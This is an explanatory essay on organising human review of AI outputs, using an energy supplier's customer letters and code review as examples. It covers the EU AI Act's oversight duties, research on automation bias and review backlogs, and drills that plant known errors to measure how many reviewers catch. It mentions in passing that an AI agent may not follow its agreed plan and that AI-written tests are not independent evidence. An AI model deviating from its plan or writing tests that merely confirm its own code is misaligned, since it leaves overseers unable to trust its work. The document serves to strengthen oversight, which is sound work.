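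Explanations that defend an answer, ticks based on an agent's own claims, and suggested answers with persuasive reasons mostly raise the reviewer's trust. They save her time by giving her the model's judgement in another form. Automatic tests of code can do the same, or they can provide independent evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an AI system writes both the code and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence. The programmer then has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. If she decides beforehand that a full refund must bring a bill to zero, testing software can run that test hundreds of times with almost no effort, and the result is independent of the code's author.

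Answering before seeing the model's answer slows review, but it can be worth the time because the reviewer forms a judgement without the model's influence. Provocations take only seconds to read and may suggest something to check, but there is no good evidence yet that they help people catch more errors.

The training experiment by Kewenig and colleagues showed that how much people like an aid is a poor guide to its value. An organisation choosing between aids can have reviewers check a mix of good outputs and outputs with known errors, with and without each aid, and count the errors they catch and the good outputs they reject.

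## Organising review at work

Suppose an energy supplier uses a model to draft replies to customers who dispute their bills. The model produces 200 drafts each working day, and a supervisor must approve each one before it goes out. She has six hours a day for this, and comparing a draft with the customer's account takes five minutes, so she can check only 72 drafts a day properly. To approve all 200, she can spend an average of 1 minute 48 seconds on each.

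### What a required check needs

A rule that somebody must approve every output achieves nothing unless the reviewer has four things:

- *Time* to make the check that the stakes call for. The supervisor has about a third of what she needs.
- *Knowledge* of what a right answer looks like, such as how a change of tariff affects an estimated bill.
- *Information* from outside the draft. If her screen shows only the letter, she can see that it is polite but not whether the meter reading in it is right.
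- *Authority* to refuse. If refused letters go out anyway after 24 hours so that the team meets its response target, her refusals change nothing.

On the last of these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. The supplier can find out which it has by asking the supervisor to refuse a dummy letter and seeing whether the letter goes out.

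A reviewer may have all four and still not check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews. AI agents draft the search terms and the report, and the researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two of them (34.9 per cent) answered 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues interpret as willingness to accept unchecked output. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

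These answers are statements of trust, and nobody observed what the same people would do with a review they had to publish. The study also had no version without checkpoints, so it can't show whether the checkpoints made people more or less careful.

A user can pass each CoSLR checkpoint with a single confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest asking for more than that at the stages where an error would do the most harm, for example by making people open a cited source. The supplier's software could similarly require the supervisor to type in the meter reading from the customer's account. She would need to open the account to do this, though she would still have to judge the rest of the letter.

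### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of these conditions compulsory. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while using them, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The legal category "high-risk" includes systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A system that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that drafts letters about bills would not.

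The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, which is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

*Article 14*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Neither article mentions the reviewer's time directly, though "support" could include it.

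Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Medical students who were told that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its advice as much as before, and a supervisor who is aware of the bias still has only 108 seconds to review each letter. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. An inspector can easily check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but can hardly check whether a tired reviewer has it in mind.

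Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer has had training and can override the system, but only an experiment could show how many faulty outputs she stops.

### The case against oversight rules

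In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. His first objection was that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. His second was that, even when oversight doesn't work, the promise of it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by pointing to the official who approved the decision.

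The energy supplier could likewise introduce a model that gets one letter in 20 wrong, assure its regulator that a person approves every reply, and blame the supervisor when a customer pays too much.

Green wanted to put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plans for human oversight. The public would then review that case.

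One reply is that if oversight works badly, organisations should test and improve it. This is closer to Green's position than it sounds, since he also asked for evidence that oversight works. A better reply is that some faults appear only in individual cases. An advance assessment would not reveal that an engineer swapped a particular customer's meter last week, but a supervisor who opens the account can see it. Checking each case is therefore worthwhile even if the institution has also justified the system as a whole.

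The objection about blame is harder to answer. Courts hold lawyers responsible for every citation in the documents they sign, which is reasonable because a lawyer can look up each case and refuse to file. A supervisor who has to approve 200 letters a day has much less control over what they say. If the supplier won't give her the time to check them or the power to refuse them, the supplier should take responsibility for them.

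### When adding a person improves the result

A reviewer with enough time may still make the output worse on average. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

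When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. This gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Reviewing a letter can involve both kinds, because the reviewer decides whether to approve it and may also rewrite it.

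The result depended more on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

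Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone limited their follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (26 October 2026) to generative AI and found the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and the measures mix speed with quality.

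The follow-up is also an example of the problem it studies, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to about 10 per cent of papers could still contain such an error, even if the second model never misses one.

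These averages don't show that an organisation should remove its reviewers, because a reviewer may be there to prevent a rare but expensive mistake, which has little effect on an average score. But if she is less reliable than the model on the subject and has no extra information, many of her changes will probably make the output worse. The supplier's supervisor adds most by checking information the model wasn't given, such as a note of a phone call, and least by second-guessing its arithmetic.

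### When drafts outrun reviewers

Early evidence suggested that AI might not greatly increase the amount of work to review. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over tasks on their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of the time reading code they then discarded. In February 2026 METR reported that a newer study pointed towards a gain in speed, but it considered the result unreliable because many developers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI.

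*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to review when output rises. The study followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that have been accepted. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for company-wide factors, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the use of AI.

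The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and the corresponding 310 at the end.

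| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. But the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment almost tripled. People may have read carefully before approving without comment, but the data can't show how often they did.

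The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but neither measure would reveal defects that nobody has noticed yet. If review becomes more lenient, a steady merge rate may even mean that worse code is getting through. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the increase in output may be smaller elsewhere.

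The picture is less alarming for AI code in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related software from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

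People who send AI-generated work without checking it leave that job to the recipient. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab published a survey in *Harvard Business Review* about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 American office workers, 40 per cent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with.

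Those figures are rough because recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and they may remember the worst cases best. The survey did not compare the time lost with the time lost to poor human work, and BetterUp sells services to employers with such problems. Still, the survey describes lost time that would not appear in a sender's own records. If one employee saves half an hour by not checking a report and a colleague spends two hours fixing it, the organisation loses 90 minutes.

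He and colleagues advise organisations to plan for review as carefully as for production, with targets for how much people review and how closely. They also advise deciding in advance which work can go ahead without a person. The energy supplier could sort its letters using the threshold for checking a single draft. If 40 of each day's 200 letters offer a refund or mention disconnection, the supervisor could spend five minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the others, which takes six hours in total. If there were 80 risky letters, those alone would take more than her whole day at five minutes each, and the supplier would need another reviewer or fewer drafts.

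### Dividing oversight between people and agents

Programmers who work with agents have started to reduce the load by doing some of the oversight before there is anything to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They identified four kinds of oversight:

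- *Control in advance* means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Planning together* means agreeing on an approach with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces that a person can test separately.
- *Monitoring* means watching the agent as it works. The developers rarely did this, possibly because their tasks were small and finished quickly.
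- *Review afterwards* means checking and correcting the result. Developers talked about this most.

The supplier could use the first kind by preventing the model from offering refunds above £50. That rule takes a few minutes to write, and the supervisor would no longer have to look for large unauthorised refunds.

Reviewing the code afterwards remained difficult. Developers found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and felt they had to reread all of it each time they asked for a correction. Many therefore took shortcuts, assuming that a good plan meant good code, treating passing tests as proof, or skimming the result. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

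Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can inspect. They may be necessary, but they are not equally safe. Tests can be good evidence if a person has checked that they cover the requirements, as one developer insisted. A plan is weak evidence, because the agent may not have followed it. People who trust the agent in an unfamiliar field review its work least where they are least able to notice a mistake. The study didn't measure how many errors any of the shortcuts let through.

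Other developers hand part of the review to software. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers delegated review to agents more than any other part of supervision. Some let agents make several rounds of routine checks before looking at the work themselves, because people and agents catch different kinds of error. They also kept some supervision for themselves so that they would still understand the work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes to look at first. If the AI ranks a dangerous change low, a busy reviewer may never reach it, so it is worth checking a few low-ranked changes at random.

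### Testing a review step with planted errors

An organisation can count approvals without learning whether its reviewers catch anything. Planting known errors measures this directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes exercises of this kind. The energy supplier could run one in five steps:

1. Collect errors that have occurred in real letters, including missing information as well as wrong facts.
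2. Put one error into each of 20 otherwise sound drafts and keep a list.
3. Mix these drafts into the normal queue over several weeks. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when.
4. Block the planted drafts from going out, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Count how many of the errors reviewers identify, and how many sound drafts they wrongly reject.

Spreading planted errors over several weeks keeps the share of faulty drafts close to normal. If 50 of a week's 1,000 drafts contain real errors, planting 20 more in one week raises the share from 5 to 7 per cent, while planting five a week for four weeks raises it only to 5.5 per cent. The share of planted errors caught is not enough to judge a reviewer, because one who rejected every draft would catch them all.

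If reviewers catch 12 of the 20, their detection rate is about 60 per cent. At that rate, they would catch about 30 of 50 real errors in 1,000 drafts and miss about 20.

A test this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the number of errors that escape could be from about 10 to 32. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 50 and 70 per cent, and the number escaping would be between 15 and 25. Very small tests are almost useless because, as Jarmak points out, if a sample contains only two defects, missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

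The supplier also won't usually know that there are 50 real errors, only how many its reviewers found. If they found 30 and catch 60 per cent, the total is about 30 / 0.6, or 50, and they missed 20. But if they catch 81 per cent, the total is about 37 and they missed seven, and if they catch 36 per cent, the total is about 83 and they missed 53. The uncertainty is wider than before because the supplier now has to use the test result to estimate the total as well.

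The supplier shouldn't give too much weight to a small improvement. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors before a training course and 15 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Four planted errors are too few to judge one reviewer's work.

Knowing which kinds of error reviewers miss can be more useful than knowing how many they catch in total. Suppose they caught 11 of 12 wrong figures but only one of eight missing facts, for a total of 12 out of 20. The gap between the two kinds is too large to put down to chance. The supplier should give its reviewers a list of what each letter must contain and not waste time on more practice with figures.

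Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and no calculation can correct for that. The supplier can check by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of letters that have already gone out. This takes more work because missed errors are rare. If 20 remain in 1,000 letters, a sample of 100 will contain only about two. If the real errors found this way are mostly of a kind the test left out, the next test should include it.

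### Choosing reviewers and keeping records

A second reviewer adds most by bringing different knowledge or answering a different question. For a letter about a disputed bill, somebody in billing could check the amount, and the person who spoke to the customer could check whether the letter answers the complaint. If both read the whole letter instead, neither may open the account. Two reviewers also tend to miss the same difficult errors, and each may relax because the other is checking too. If each caught 60 per cent of errors independently, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and catch 84 per cent, but shared blind spots and less careful checking are likely to make the real figure lower.

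The person who asked for an output usually knows best what it is for but may not know the subject, while a specialist who can judge the content may not know its purpose. An organisation should therefore name who is responsible for checking the output's purpose and who for checking its content, and give both the right to stop the work. When either is away, someone with the same information and enough time has to cover for them.

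A useful record of a review contains:

- the version of the output that the reviewer saw, and the model that produced it
- what the reviewer checked, and against which source
- what they left unchecked
- what they changed, and why
- the decision, with their name and the date
- any error that came to light afterwards.

A review record such as "Approved, 14:05" shows only that somebody pressed a button. Writing "Checked the reading and refund against the account; did not check the tariff wording" takes ten seconds longer, but if a customer later complains about the tariff, the supplier can see that the reviewer didn't check it and can find the other letters with the same gap. For low-risk letters, a few tick boxes would be enough, provided the software doesn't tick them in advance.

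These records are more useful for finding faults in the process than for ranking people. A supplier that rewards its supervisor for approving letters quickly will get quick approvals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure was the number of merged pull requests, which rose but did not show that people were examining a smaller share of the code.
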